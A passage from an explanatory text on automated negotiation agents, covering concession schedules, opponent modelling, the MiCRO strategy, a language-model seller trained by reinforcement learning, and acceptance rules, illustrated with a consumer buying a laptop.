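The exponential formula needs a κ above 0 because zero has no logarithm. With κ at 0.1, both formulas start at $720 but then diverge. For a Boulware agent with β = 0.2, the polynomial offer in round nine is $826, while the exponential offer is only $747 and has to rise by $153 in the last round. For a conceder with β = 5, the polynomial offer in round one is $834 and the exponential offer is $751, but the two are within $10 of each other by round five.

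Resource-dependent tactics use the same idea but respond to something other than the clock, such as how many sellers the agent is talking to. In one version, the agent keeps recalculating its deadline:

T = time now + μ · (number of sellers) / (average messages exchanged with each)

The constant μ is a reasonable time for the agent to spend on one seller. With μ at ten rounds, an agent that has exchanged an average of five messages with each of three sellers will negotiate for up to six more rounds. If two sellers drop out and the conversation with the third reaches ten messages, the limit falls to one more round. In another version, α depends directly on the remaining resource r: α = κ + (1 − κ) · exp(−r). If r is the number of sellers and κ is 0, the laptop agent offers $710 with three sellers, $727 with two and $774 with one.

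An agent can also mix tactics, including imitative ones that copy the other side's concessions, by taking a weighted average of the prices they produce. In round five, giving the Boulware price three times the weight of the linear price yields an offer of about $730. The agent can change the weights during the talks to move smoothly from one bargaining style to another.

### Choosing among equally good packages

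If the firm can also vary the warranty and delivery, many offers may match the agent's aspiration level. With the weights of 0.7 for price, 0.2 for warranty and 0.1 for delivery, all six packages below are worth 0.30 to the buyer. The last column is calculated with assumed costs to the firm of $25 for each year of warranty and $10 for fast delivery.

| Package | Price | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
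| No warranty, slow delivery | $814 | $54 |
| One-year warranty, slow delivery | $843 | $58 |
| Two-year warranty, slow delivery | $871 | $61 |
| No warranty, fast delivery | $843 | $73 |
| One-year warranty, fast delivery | $871 | $76 |
| Two-year warranty, fast delivery | $900 | $80 |

The simplest rule is to send the offer whose utility is nearest the aspiration level. This rule doesn't account for the firm's preferences, so the agent might send the first package when the last would suit the buyer just as well and earn the firm $26 more. The agent has a better chance of a deal, without conceding anything, if it uses its opponent model to pick the best package for the firm among those that suit the buyer equally well.

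That advantage depends on the model's accuracy. If the second year of warranty actually costs the firm $70, the last package earns it only $35, less than half what it would earn on a one-year warranty with fast delivery. An agent with no evidence about the firm's preferences may do better by offering different packages at the same level and seeing how the firm responds. The nearest-level rule is also good enough when price is the only issue. If the firm sells only a few fixed bundles, the nearest one may fall slightly below the aspiration level, so a cautious designer would restrict the choice to bundles at or above it.

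*Using Similarity Criteria to Make Issue Trade-Offs in Automated Negotiations* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 2002) describes a way to take the firm's preferences into account without estimating its costs. Among packages that are equally good for the consumer, the agent proposes the one most similar to the firm's last offer. If the firm has just proposed a two-year warranty and fast delivery for $960, the agent asks for the same package at $900. This works well when the firm's proposals reflect what it prefers to sell, which they may not if its agent opens with the same standard bundle for everyone.

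### How the schedules performed in 1998

Faratin and colleagues tested nine kinds of tactic: three time-dependent, three resource-dependent and three imitative. They paired every tactic with every other in 200 randomly generated settings, with one buyer and one seller bargaining over a price. The two sides' price ranges always overlapped, so a deal was possible. A failed negotiation scored zero.

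In the first runs, buyers unexpectedly did better than sellers using the same tactics. This was partly because two of the imitative tactics copied percentage changes, so a seller matching a buyer's concession gave up more money, since its price was higher. The buyer also always moved first, at time zero, and by the time a conceding seller made its first offer, that offer was already close to the lowest price it would accept. The researchers then chose the first mover at random.

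When there was plenty of time, linear agents did best, together with the resource-dependent agents that conceded at a similarly steady pace. Imitative agents followed closely, then Boulware agents, which the researchers had expected to do best, and conceders came last. The Boulware agents got good prices when they reached a deal, but they reached far fewer deals. They were also extreme, holding their price almost until the deadline, and milder versions did better.

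With short deadlines, most tactics made fewer deals and earned less, though linear agents still did best. Conceders came closest to maintaining their rate of agreement, and they overtook the Boulware agents. The slower resource-dependent agents fell behind because they paced their concessions by the length of the conversation and ignored the deadline.

A separate test varied the seller's opening price, with a fairly long deadline and a buyer that opened low. Sellers that opened near the top of their range did better than those that opened near the bottom, whose first offers were often already acceptable to the buyer. But negotiations took more rounds when the seller opened high, and Boulware sellers closed fewer deals, though at better prices.

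These results make a linear schedule a sensible default against an unknown opponent, but they do not show which tactic to use against a particular one. Faratin and colleagues averaged each tactic's score over all nine opponents and left the individual pairings for later work. They also predicted that a population of only Boulware agents, which concede late, would behave quite differently from a mixed one. A laptop buyer faces one firm's agent, and if most firms' agents concede late, an average that includes many softer opponents will overstate how well her agent is likely to do.

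### Working out the schedule instead of choosing it

A designer who uses these formulas still has to pick β, usually by guesswork or trial and error. *Optimal Non-adaptive Concession Strategies with Incomplete Information* (Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues, 2014) derives the whole sequence of offers from the number of rounds left and a belief about the other side's limit. Its example is a house seller who would accept as little as $250,000, hopes for $300,000, and thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $200,000 to $300,000. With one offer left, the seller should ask for $275,000. With ten left, the seller should start at $293,055.

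The same reasoning applies to the laptop. Suppose the buyer's agent thinks the firm's lowest price is equally likely to be anywhere from $700 to $900. If it has one offer left, it should offer $800, which gives it an even chance of saving $100, or $50 on average. With two offers left, the agent loses less if the firm refuses the first, because it can still expect to save $50 with the last one. It should therefore aim to save $125, halfway between the largest possible saving of $200 and the $50 it expects if the firm refuses, so it should offer $775.

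Repeating the calculation backwards gives a plan for all ten rounds: $728, $730, $733, $736, $740, $745, $752, $761, $775 and $800. In terms of utility, if B(j) is what the agent should demand with j offers left, then

B(1) = 1/2 and B(j + 1) = 1/2 + B(j)²/2

The plan resembles a Boulware schedule for most of its length but stops at $800, because buying at $900 would save the buyer nothing.

In Baarslag and colleagues' tests, an agent using this method earned more than every rival, including the top three agents from ANAC 2012, at every number of rounds from 1 to 100. Its lead was largest when it could make only one offer, because many rivals held out for a high price and got no deal. However, the test agents could not learn from counter-offers, which put rivals that relied on the opponent's behaviour at a disadvantage.

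The derived plan also takes no account of refusals. If the firm turns down $775 and its limit is fixed, that limit must be above $775, so the chance that it will accept $800 falls from one in two to one in five. Baarslag and colleagues acknowledge that their agent overestimates its chances for this reason. If the firm accepts any price above a fixed limit, an agent that accounts for refusals should space its ten offers evenly from $718 to $882. With a limit of $760, the original plan gets the better price, $761 in round eight, compared with $773 in round four under even spacing. With a limit of $820, the original plan never gets a deal, while even spacing gets one at $827 in round seven. Even spacing also fits the success of linear agents in 1998, although a patient firm may not accept the first price above its limit.

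Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues, in *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time-Sensitive Domains* (2015), extended the method to deals with several issues and to talks in which each further offer has a cost. Their agent starts with an estimate of the probability that the other side will accept each possible offer. It then looks for the set of offers with the highest expected payoff:

p₁U₁ + (1 − p₁)[p₂U₂ + (1 − p₂)(…)] − c(k)

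Here p is the chance that the other side accepts an offer, U is the offer's utility to the agent, and c(k) is the cost of allowing for k offers. The paper proves that, whichever offers the agent selects, it should send them from best to worst for itself. The order of two neighbouring offers matters only if the other side would accept both, because the agent then gets whichever it sends first.

To choose the set, the agent starts with the single most promising offer and keeps adding whichever one raises the expected payoff most, until the next addition would cost more than it brings in. This simple procedure finds the best set as long as the cost of each extra offer never falls. Suppose the laptop agent is considering four prices:

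| Price | Saving | Estimated chance that the firm accepts | Expected saving if sent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $740 | $160 | 20% | $32 |
| $780 | $120 | 40% | $48 |
| $820 | $80 | 70% | $56 |
| $860 | $40 | 90% | $36 |

It picks $820 first. Trying $780 before that raises the expected saving from $56 to about $82, and trying $740 before both raises it to about $97. A final offer of $860 adds only another $5. The more each offer costs the buyer in time and trouble, the higher the agent should open here and the fewer offers it should make. At $10 an offer, it should plan on $740, $780 and $820; at $20, on $780 and $820; and at $30, on $820 alone.

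The agent repeats the calculation after every reply, using its latest estimates. When the negotiation covers several issues, the method also tends to select packages that suit both sides. In a test case about bicycle parts with 180 possible deals, the ninth offer it selected was the 47th best for the agent, but the other side valued it highly and so was likely to accept.

Baarslag and colleagues compared this agent with a linear one and with the winners of ANAC from 2010 to 2012. In a grocery scenario with 1,600 possible deals and 15 rounds, it scored 0.95, against 0.89 for the best of the others. In a laptop scenario with 27 possible deals, it tied with one other agent at 0.88. But it had a large advantage, because the researchers gave it the opponent's true acceptance probabilities. The tests therefore show how much an agent can gain by planning with an accurate forecast of what the opponent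 will accept. A real buyer's agent would have to produce that forecast itself.

### How a schedule goes wrong

A buyer's agent can open so low that the firm leaves. If the agent opened at $400 and raised its offer by $50 a round, it would not reach the firm's cost until round nine. By round four or five, the firm's agent could reasonably conclude that no deal was possible and turn to another customer. The 1998 experiments could not show this risk because their agents gave up only when time ran out. When the problem occurs, the buyer's agent's records show that the other side ended talks early, while the two prices were still far apart.

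Two agents that both concede late can also fail to reach a deal when their deadlines differ. Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, proved that two time-dependent agents always reach a deal if their price ranges overlap and they have the same deadline, since each will offer its limit at the end. The proof does not cover different deadlines. Suppose both laptop agents use e = 5, but the buyer's agent has a deadline of ten rounds and the firm's agent has twelve to come down from $1,000 to $760. In round ten the buyer's agent makes its final offer of $900. The firm's agent is about to ask for $904, so it refuses, and the talks end with a $4 gap even though the two sides' limits overlapped by $140. Records of such failures show large concessions in the last rounds and a small remaining gap. If both agents had used e = 2, the firm's agent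 would have asked for $865 in round nine, and the buyer's agent could have accepted.

A smooth concession curve is easy to predict, especially if it rises in equal steps. A Boulware agent reveals less at first, because offers of $700 in round one and $706 in round five fit many different schedules. But by round nine, a firm's agent that has seen $700, $766 and $818 can estimate the exponent, and the limit to within a few dollars. It then has good reason to wait for the last offer. A buyer whose agent is this predictable will get deals late and close to her limit, whatever the firm's costs. Ending the schedule below the limit or changing the schedule during the talks helps more than adding small random changes to each offer, which makes the calculation less precise but does not hide the trend.

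Holding out can also lose the consumer more than it gains. If a deal loses a tenth of its value by the deadline, saving $100 at the start is worth as much as saving $111 at the end, and a patient agent may well find the extra $11. If a deal loses half its value, the agent would need to save $200, which would mean buying the laptop for $700, less than the firm paid for it. Faratin and colleagues saw a similar effect when they charged agents for every message. Boulware agents, which sent the most messages, earned more than conceders without the charge and less with it. An agent that holds out too long can look successful if its owner checks only the prices, so she should also subtract the value lost to delay.

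## Adjusting concessions to the firm's behaviour

An agent that follows a fixed schedule makes the same offers to a firm that drops its price quickly as to one that never lowers it. An agent that reacts to the firm's behaviour can do better, but the firm can then steer the agent's offers.

### Copying the firm's concessions

The simplest reaction is tit-for-tat, in which an agent matches the other side's concessions with similar ones. Faratin and colleagues defined three versions. Let b be the buyer's last offer, f(0) the firm's latest price, f(1) the price before that, and so on. The buyer's next offer is then

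- relative: b · f(δ) / f(δ − 1)
- absolute: b + f(δ) − f(δ − 1) ± a random amount of up to M
- averaged: b · f(γ) / f(0)

When δ is 1, the agent copies the firm's latest concession, and when δ is larger, it copies an older one. If a formula gives a price outside the agent's range, the agent uses the nearest price within the range, so the laptop buyer's agent never offers more than $900.

If the firm lowers its price from $1,000 to $970, the ratio of the old price to the new one is 1.031, so a buyer offering $700 moves to about $722 under the relative tactic. Under the absolute tactic, with no random amount, she moves to $730. If the firm then stays at $970, her offer doesn't change either. If the firm instead goes back up to $990, the relative tactic lowers her offer from $722 to $707. Two agents that copied each other exactly could get stuck, so the random amount is included to get them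 moving again.

The averaged tactic bases each new offer on the firm's last γ concessions instead of a single one. Despite its name, it applies the whole change over that period to every new offer. If the firm cuts its price by 2% a round and γ is 3, the buyer's agent raises its offer by about 6% a round. Taking the γth root of the ratio of the firm's price at the start of the period to its latest price would give a true average.

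Tit-for-tat also makes the final price depend heavily on where the two sides start. The relative tactic keeps the product of the two prices constant. If the buyer starts at $700 and the firm at $1,000, they meet at the square root of 700,000, or about $837, however many steps the firm takes. The absolute tactic keeps the sum constant, so they meet at $850. If the firm had listed the same laptop at $1,100, the buyer would pay about $877 under the relative tactic or $900 under the absolute one. Her agent should therefore ignore price cuts that only bring an inflated list price down to what similar laptops cost.

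Copying the firm's concessions is harder when it can also concede on the warranty or delivery, because the agent must decide how much each concession counts. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, in *A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations*, describe an agent that cooperates at first and then responds in kind. It reached the final of ANAC 2011. Buron, Guessoum and Ductor (2019), in *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent*, describe it as extending the 1998 imitative tactics by adding learning.

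### Estimating what the firm cares about

Each offer from the firm contains some evidence about its preferences. The quickest way to use it is to count how often each option appears. Suppose the firm's agent has made five offers:

| Offer | Price | Warranty | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $980 | none | slow |
| 2 | $975 | none | slow |
| 3 | $970 | none | fast |
| 4 | $960 | none | slow |
| 5 | $965 | one year | fast |

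A frequency model is based on the assumption that the firm prefers the options it proposes most often. Each option's score is its count divided by the count of the most frequent option for the same issue. "No warranty" appears four times in the firm's offers and "one year" once, so they score 1 and 0.25. Slow delivery appears three times and fast delivery twice, so they score 1 and 0.67.

The model also assumes that the firm cares most about the issues it changes least. The warranty stayed the same in three of the four steps between offers, and delivery in one. If each issue starts with a weight of 0.5 and gains 0.1 whenever it stays the same, the totals are 0.8 for the warranty and 0.6 for delivery. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.57 and 0.43.

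The agent can now compare how two requests score for the firm. Fast delivery without a warranty scores 0.57 × 1 + 0.43 × 0.67, or 0.86. A one-year warranty with slow delivery scores 0.57. The two extras are worth the same to the buyer under her first set of weights, so the agent should ask for fast delivery. This is the right choice if fast delivery costs the firm $10 and a one-year warranty costs it $25, as in the earlier example.

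Counting works poorly for prices, since the firm may never name the same one twice. Buron and colleagues therefore use Bayesian learning, which can handle both prices and separate options. The agent starts with several hypotheses about the firm's preferences and shifts its belief towards those that best explain the firm's offers. Bayesian learning usually requires an assumption about how the firm concedes, and Buron and colleagues assume a roughly constant rate.

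In the laptop example, the agent starts with two hypotheses about the firm's costs and considers them equally likely. Under the first, a year of warranty costs the firm $60 and fast delivery costs it $10. Under the second, the warranty costs $10 and fast delivery $60. The agent expects each new offer to cost the firm about $20 more than the last, with a standard deviation of $20.

The firm asks for $980 with slow delivery, then for $980 with fast delivery. This concession costs it $10 under the first hypothesis and $60 under the second. With normally distributed errors, the likelihoods are proportional to

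- first hypothesis: exp[−(10 − 20)² / (2 · 20²)] = 0.88
- second hypothesis: exp[−(60 − 20)² / (2 · 20²)] = 0.14

The first hypothesis now has a probability of 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.14), or about 87%. Weighting the two hypotheses by their probabilities gives an estimated cost of $53 for the warranty and $17 for fast delivery. If the firm next cuts the price by $20 and changes nothing else, that move is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the estimates stay the same.

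The method can go wrong if the firm does not concede steadily. A firm that wanted a quick sale might really have given up $60 in one step, and the agent would then have misread a generous offer.

### Predicting the firm's next move

An agent can also predict the firm's next offer without knowing the reasons behind it. Buron and colleagues use Gaussian process regression, which forecasts a value from earlier ones and estimates the uncertainty of the forecast. The two formulas are

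- prediction = K\* K⁻¹ y
- variance = K\*\* − K\* K⁻¹ K\*ᵀ

K contains the similarity between every pair of past rounds, K\* contains the similarity of the coming round to each past one, and K\*\* is the similarity of the coming round to itself. The past values are in y. The kernel, the function that measures similarity, usually gives more weight to recent rounds.

Suppose the agent expected the firm to ask for $980, $960 and $940 in the first three rounds, but the first two prices were $985 and $975. The values in y are the differences, 5 and 15. If the similarity of two rounds d apart is exp(−d²/2), the formula multiplies the first difference by −0.37 and the second by 0.83. The forecast for the third round is therefore about $951, which is $11 above the original expectation. If the original expectation had a standard deviation of $20, the forecast has a standard deviation of about $15.

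The accuracy of the forecasts depends on the kernel. Buron and colleagues ran 25 random sessions between finalists from ANAC 2014 and forecast the offers of both sides. The average distance between the predicted and actual offers was 43.3 with a common kernel, the radial basis function, more than double the 17.8 with the rational quadratic kernel. These distances combine several issues, so they don't measure the likely error in dollars.

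### How much the models help

Better forecasts do not automatically lead to better deals. Buron and colleagues put their two models into an agent that uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in Go programs. The agent simulates many continuations of the talks and favours the moves that lead to good results. It was designed for negotiations without a known deadline. A random agent, a tit-for-tat agent and the 2011 finalist all failed to beat it. However, this result does not show how much the models contributed, because the agent also looked ahead and its rivals did not.

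Vente and colleagues note that researchers often measure a model's value by comparing an agent's results with and without it. Even a perfect model can improve those results by only a limited amount. Given the opponent's true acceptance probabilities, the 2015 agent from Baarslag's group won one scenario and only tied for first in another, and an agent that has to estimate them will usually gain less. Among the six laptop packages that the buyer liked equally, a perfect model of the firm's preferences could add at most $26 of value for the two sides to split.

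In 2022 Dave de Jonge showed how well an agent could do without any model at all. His strategy, MiCRO, stands for "minimal concession in reply to new offers". It sorts every possible deal from best to worst for its own side and works down the list, moving on only if the other side has kept up:

```
list = all deals the buyer would accept, best first
made = 0                 # different offers sent
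received = 0             # different offers from the firm

on each turn:
    if made <= received and the list has another deal:
        candidate = next deal on the list
    else:
        candidate = an offer already sent

    if the firm's last offer is at least as good as
       the worst deal the agent is now ready to propose:
        accept it
    otherwise:
        send candidate and update made
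```

Suppose the list for the laptop runs from $700 to $900 in steps of $20. The buyer's agent opens at $700, and the firm asks for $980. That is a new offer, so the agent moves to $720. The firm asks for $960, and the agent moves to $740. If the firm now repeats $960, the agent has sent three different offers and received only two, so it repeats one of its earlier offers. It moves to $760 only after the firm makes another new offer.

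MiCRO outperformed the strongest entrants from ANAC 2012, 2013, 2018 and 2019. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025), which extends the strategy to talks between more than two parties, describes MiCRO's earlier results as similar to or better than those of most leading strategies. De Jonge took MiCRO's success as a sign that the usual test scenarios were too simple, which seems right. Opponent models may still be useful in harder negotiations, but a designer who adds one should check that the agent beats MiCRO.

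MiCRO has no parameters to tune, but when a price can take any value, someone still has to choose the step size. The laptop agent would have reached only $709 by round ten with $1 steps, but could have reached $880 with $20 steps. Step size matters less in tournaments with a fixed list of deals and time for thousands of offers. MiCRO also counts each new offer from the firm regardless of how much the price changes, so with $20 steps, a firm could lower its price by a dollar at a time and get a $20 concession each time.

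### Learning a strategy from practice

A designer can use reinforcement learning instead of writing a rule for each situation. The agent then tries different actions and repeats those that earn a high reward. An early example is *RLBOA* (2019), by Bakker, Hammond and colleagues, which kept the three-part BOA design but learned the bidding strategy. Their agent converted every deal into its utility, which kept the problem small and let the agent use the same strategy for laptops and phone contracts.

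It used a method called Q-learning, which stores an estimate Q of the eventual reward for each action a in each situation s. After each move, the agent updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [r + g · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, η is the learning rate, and g determines how much later rewards count. Suppose the agent estimates that holding its price with two rounds left is worth 0.20. If it holds and the firm accepts at a utility of 0.30, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 0.21. Over many practice sessions, the agent learns when holding its price is worthwhile. Bakker and colleagues found that such an agent learned strategies that performed well and carried over to new opponents and scenarios.

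More recent work trains language models in a similar way. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) cites two other 2026 papers in which reinforcement learning improved language models at one-to-one bargaining. The study itself trains a seller to deal with several buyers at once.

### A seller trained to choose among buyers

In this experiment, the seller had one item to sell and three potential buyers. It could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, so it could not bargain fully with all of them. The buyers could not see each other's conversations. One could pay 40 to 55% of the list price, another 65 to 80% and the third 100 to 115%, but the seller did not know which was which. All three opened at 25 to 30% of the list price, so their first offers revealed little about how much each could pay.

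The seller's reward for a deal was

(price − cost) / (list price − cost)

up to a maximum of 1. It received 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it broke a rule, for example by offering to sell below cost. For the laptop, this is the same formula as the firm's utility.

Liu and colleagues trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B, on 802 products in 72 steps. At first it offered to sell below cost in about a quarter of the negotiations, but by step 12 it had almost stopped. Up to about step 30, it mainly learned to close more deals, though at prices barely above cost. After that, it learned to check several buyers, pick the one with the most money and hold out for a high price.

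On 128 new products, the trained seller compared with two others as follows:

| Seller | Reached a deal | Share of possible profit per deal | Deals that went to the richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 82.8% | 70.0% | 99.5% |
| Same model, untrained | 35.5% | 4.8% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 68.0% | 18.1% | 38.2% |

GPT-5.1, which is no longer a current model, was the best of the twelve untrained sellers. It contacted 2.9 buyers on average and the trained seller contacted 2.5, so the trained seller's advantage did not come from talking to more people.

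In one negotiation, the trained model was selling a baby stroller bag that had a list price of $34.99 and cost the seller $18.75. It quoted the full list price to all three buyers. One buyer raised its offer from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the model accepted after conceding nothing. The untrained model had sold the same product for $19 to the first buyer it contacted.

Liu and colleagues also tested the seller against five buyers whose budgets and opening offers followed no set pattern. The seller now closed 70.7% of negotiations, compared with 95.1% for GPT-5.1, but kept 77% of the possible profit on each deal, compared with 42%. Its average reward was still higher, at 0.54 against 0.40, but its lead was smaller than before. This was partly because the richest buyer made the highest opening offer 64% of the time, which made it easier for every seller to choose a buyer.

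A lone buyer's agent would not see such a seller's other conversations. If another customer will pay $950 for the only laptop in stock, the agent cannot win it by offering $900 or less and should buy from the other shop. The agent cannot verify a claim that this customer exists, but it doesn't need to, because the claim does not change the price elsewhere. To make 70% of the possible profit, the firm would charge $928 for the laptop, which the buyer should refuse whether or not the claim is true.

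The result may not apply to a firm with hundreds of identical laptops, since selling one to this buyer would not stop it from selling another to someone richer. The richest buyers in the main test could also pay at least the full list price, and the experiment did not let them buy from a cheaper shop. A consumer who sets her limit by the price at other shops is better protected, however much money she has.

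She should still not copy the buyer who went from $10.45 to $32.50 without getting a concession. A tit-for-tat agent would have stayed near its opening offer, although the seller would then probably have turned to someone else. Losing the seller would matter for a rare item but not for a laptop available elsewhere at $900. Her agent could also bargain with several sellers at once, so that she had others to turn to. Liu and colleagues leave markets with competition on both sides to future work.

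### How a firm can exploit an adaptive agent

Vente and colleagues note that an agent can get better deals by demanding more from opponents known to concede easily. This gives a firm a reason to look tougher than it is. Suppose the buyer's agent thinks the firm is equally likely to be flexible, meaning it would accept $780, or tough, meaning it would accept nothing below $880. The agent also expects a flexible firm to hold its price in half of all rounds and a tough firm to hold in 90% of them. After the firm has held for three rounds, the agent's estimate of the probability that it is flexible falls from 50% to 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.729), or about 15%.

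If the agent has one offer left, the drop from 50% to 15% changes its decision. At 50%, offering $780 saves the buyer an average of $60 against the other shop's $900, while offering $880 saves a guaranteed $20. At 15%, the $780 offer saves only about $18 on average, so the agent offers $880. A flexible firm can therefore gain $100 by pretending to be tough for three rounds. If every flexible firm knows this and holds its price, holding is no longer evidence that a firm is tough, and the agent should go back to 50%. Designers should estimate these probabilities from firms that have met similar buying agents, since firms that haven't may behave more honestly.

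A firm can also make concessions that cost it very little. If it insisted on slow delivery in its first five offers, a frequency model would rate delivery as very important to the firm. When the firm then agreed to fast delivery, an agent that matches the firm's apparent sacrifice might raise its offer by $60, although the change costs the firm only $10. The agent can avoid this by valuing the concession at what it is worth to the buyer. With her first set of weights, fast delivery is worth about $29, so the agent should not pay more than that for it.

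The same rule would protect MiCRO from a firm that lowers its price by a dollar at a time. The agent could wait until the firm's offers have improved by at least $20 in total, measured on the buyer's scale, before making another $20 concession. This makes the agent more rigid, and a firm that started close to its lowest price would have little left to give. The agent therefore also needs a schedule, so that it can still make a reasonable last offer to a firm that has barely moved.

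Early offers can mislead a model even if the firm is not trying to deceive anyone. A firm's agent may start with the same standard package for every customer. If it makes six identical offers, it must then make at least seven with a different warranty before the new option has the higher count. The buyer's agent can give recent offers more weight, but a firm could then mislead it with just one or two. A more reliable check is to propose two packages that the buyer likes equally, one with a warranty and one with fast delivery, and see which gets the better price in reply. This takes two of the ten rounds, so it is worth doing only if the result could change the package the buyer's agent asks for.

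## Rules for accepting or rejecting an offer

Before each reply, the buyer's agent has two prices to compare: the one the firm has just asked for and the one it plans to offer in return. If it accepts the firm's price, it gives up any better offer the firm would have made later. If it holds out, the talks may end without a deal, and the buyer pays $900 at the other shop. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, call this the acceptance dilemma and write it as a product:

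average utility = share of talks that end in a deal × average utility of those deals

An agent that settles for mediocre offers closes more deals but saves less on each. For example, an agent that closes all ten purchases at $850 saves its users $50 on each, or $500 in total. One that holds out for $820 saves them $80 on each purchase but closes only six, for a total of $480.

### Four basic rules

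Baarslag and colleagues searched the agents from ANAC 2010 and several well-known earlier ones for acceptance rules that a designer could combine with any bidding strategy, and found four basic types. Below, u is the agent's own utility and t is the share of the available time that has passed.

- next offer: accept if s · u(firm's offer) + g ≥ u(agent's next offer)
- previous offer: accept if s · u(firm's offer) + g ≥ u(agent's previous offer)
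- fixed threshold: accept if u(firm's offer) ≥ c
- elapsed time: accept if t ≥ t₀

When the scale factor s is 1 and the gap g is 0, an agent using the next-offer rule accepts any offer at least as good as the one it was about to make. Raising s or g makes the agent less strict. On the laptop's price scale, a gap of 0.04 lets the agent pay $8 more than its next offer. A scale factor of 1.02 adds $2 of leeway if the firm asks for $800 and none if it asks for $900.

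Existing agents used these values:

| Agent | Next offer | Previous offer | Threshold | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware and conceder schedules | s = 1 | | | |
| IAMhaggler | s = 1.02 | s = 1.02 | 0.88 | |
| FSEGA | s = 1 | s = 1.03 | 1 | |
| Bayesian agent | s = 1.03 | s = 1.03 | | |
| ABMP | | s = 1, g = 0.02 | | |
| Agent Smith | | s = 1 | 0.9 | 0.92 |

IAMhaggler accepts an offer if any of its three conditions holds. The previous-offer condition matters only when the agent is about to demand more than last time. The threshold lets the agent accept an unexpectedly good offer at once, for instance if the firm's agent makes a mistake.

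The next-offer rule works only if the agent prepares its counter-offer before deciding whether to accept, as it does in the BOA design. *A Survey on Bilateral Multi-Round Cloud-SLA Negotiation Strategies* (Pittl, Mach and Schikuta, 2025), which covers agents that buy and sell computing services, puts the decision before the counter-offer. An agent that follows that order can use the other three rules but not the next-offer rule.

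### One firm, three deals

Suppose the firm's agent lists the laptop at $1,000 in round zero and then asks for $970, $945, $925, $905, $885, $870, $855, $840, $825 and $810 in rounds one to ten. It names its price first in each round, follows this sequence whatever the buyer's agent does, and never accepts an offer. The buyer's agent uses the plain next-offer rule with one of the three schedules described earlier. The table shows the offer the buyer's agent is about to send when it receives the firm's price.

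| Round | Firm asks | Conceder's next offer | Linear agent's next offer | Boulware agent's next offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $885 | $874 | $800 | $706 |
| 6 | $870 | $881: accepts $870 | $820 | $716 |
| 7 | $855 | | $840 | $734 |
| 8 | $840 | | $860: accepts $840 | $766 |
| 9 | $825 | | | $818 |
| 10 | $810 | | | $900: accepts $810 |

All three agents use the same acceptance rule, but the conceder pays $60 more than the Boulware agent. The rule compares the firm's price with the agent's own plans, so an agent that plans to concede early also accepts early. A real firm might have treated the conceder better than this one does, since a firm whose laptop cost $760 could well have accepted the conceder's round-one offer of $826.

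The Boulware agent gets the best price only if it can still reply in round ten. If the session ends on the firm's message, or the acceptance arrives a moment late, the buyer pays $900 after her agent has turned down five lower prices.

A gap of 0.08, or $16, removes that risk. The Boulware agent then accepts $825 in round nine, because its own next offer would have been $818. The other two agents also buy a round earlier, and each of the three pays $15 more than before. The conceder and the linear agent gain very little for the extra $15, because they were in no danger of missing the deadline. In the last round, the linear and Boulware agents are ready to offer $900, so a $16 gap would let them accept $916. The agent should therefore check the buyer's limit before it applies the rule.

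The previous-offer rule would also produce these three deals. The linear agent's deal would barely meet the rule, because the agent offered $840 in round seven and the firm asked for exactly $840 in round eight. If the firm had asked for $841, the agent would have waited another round.

Neither of the remaining rules suits this purchase by itself. IAMhaggler's threshold of 0.88 corresponds to a price of $724, which this firm never reaches. A threshold of 0.45 would get the laptop for $810, but the buyer would have to know the firm's final price in advance to choose that threshold. Agent Smith's time rule would also buy at $810, because 92% of the time has not passed until round ten, but it would have accepted an offer of $990 at that point too.

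### Comparing an offer with the firm's recent ones

The next-offer rule depends on the agent's own schedule of offers to bring the two sides together. For example, the calculated plan in the section on concessions ends with an offer of $800. This firm's last price is $810, so the agent never accepts it and offers $800 instead. The buyer saves another $10 if the firm agrees, but loses a certain saving of $90 if it refuses.

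Baarslag and colleagues designed a combined condition for such cases. It keeps the next-offer rule throughout and adds a second way to accept near the deadline:

accept if u(firm's offer) ≥ u(agent's next offer), or if t ≥ t₀ and u(firm's offer) ≥ A

The agent bases the standard A on the offers it has already received. In two versions, it looks back over a window as long as the time it has left, assuming the firm's recent offers are a good sample of those still to come. With two rounds left, for example, it looks back two rounds. A is then either the best or the average of the offers in that window. In a third version, A is the best offer the agent has received at any time.

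Suppose the firm's agent tries different packages, and those in rounds six, seven and eight are worth 0.41, 0.28 and 0.36 to the buyer. All earlier packages were worse, and her agent still plans to ask for more than any of them. In round eight, the average over the window is 0.35, so an agent using the average accepts the latest package, while one using the best refuses it because it is worth less than 0.41. If round nine brings a package worth 0.38, the window covers only rounds eight and nine, and the agent using the best in the window accepts. An agent that requires the best offer ever received would still need 0.41.

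With the original firm and t₀ set at round eight, the combined condition makes the Boulware agent pay $840. That price is lower than the earlier offers of $870 and $855, so the agent calculates that a better one is unlikely, although the firm was about to offer $825 and then $810. The condition predicts future offers from the level of past ones and ignores any trend in them.

When a firm lowers its price every round, its latest price is always the best so far. All three versions then accept as soon as t₀ arrives, just as a rule based only on time would. Comparing an offer with earlier ones becomes useful when offers go up and down in value to the buyer, as they do when a firm's agent varies the package. Even if the firm concedes steadily, buying at $840 can be sensible. It saves $60 for certain, while waiting two more rounds saves $90 if the deal is still available, so buying now is better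 if the chance of losing the deal by waiting is more than one in three.

A firm that knows the condition can exploit it, because it compares the firm's offers only with one another and with the agent's next offer. The firm could ask for $899 until round seven and $898 in round eight, and a Boulware agent would accept. Worse, if the firm's last three prices were $980, $970 and $960, the agent would accept $960. The condition has no check against this because Baarslag and colleagues built it for sessions in which failing to agree was worth zero and no deal was worth less. A consumer's version should start with her limit:

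```
to judge the firm's offer:
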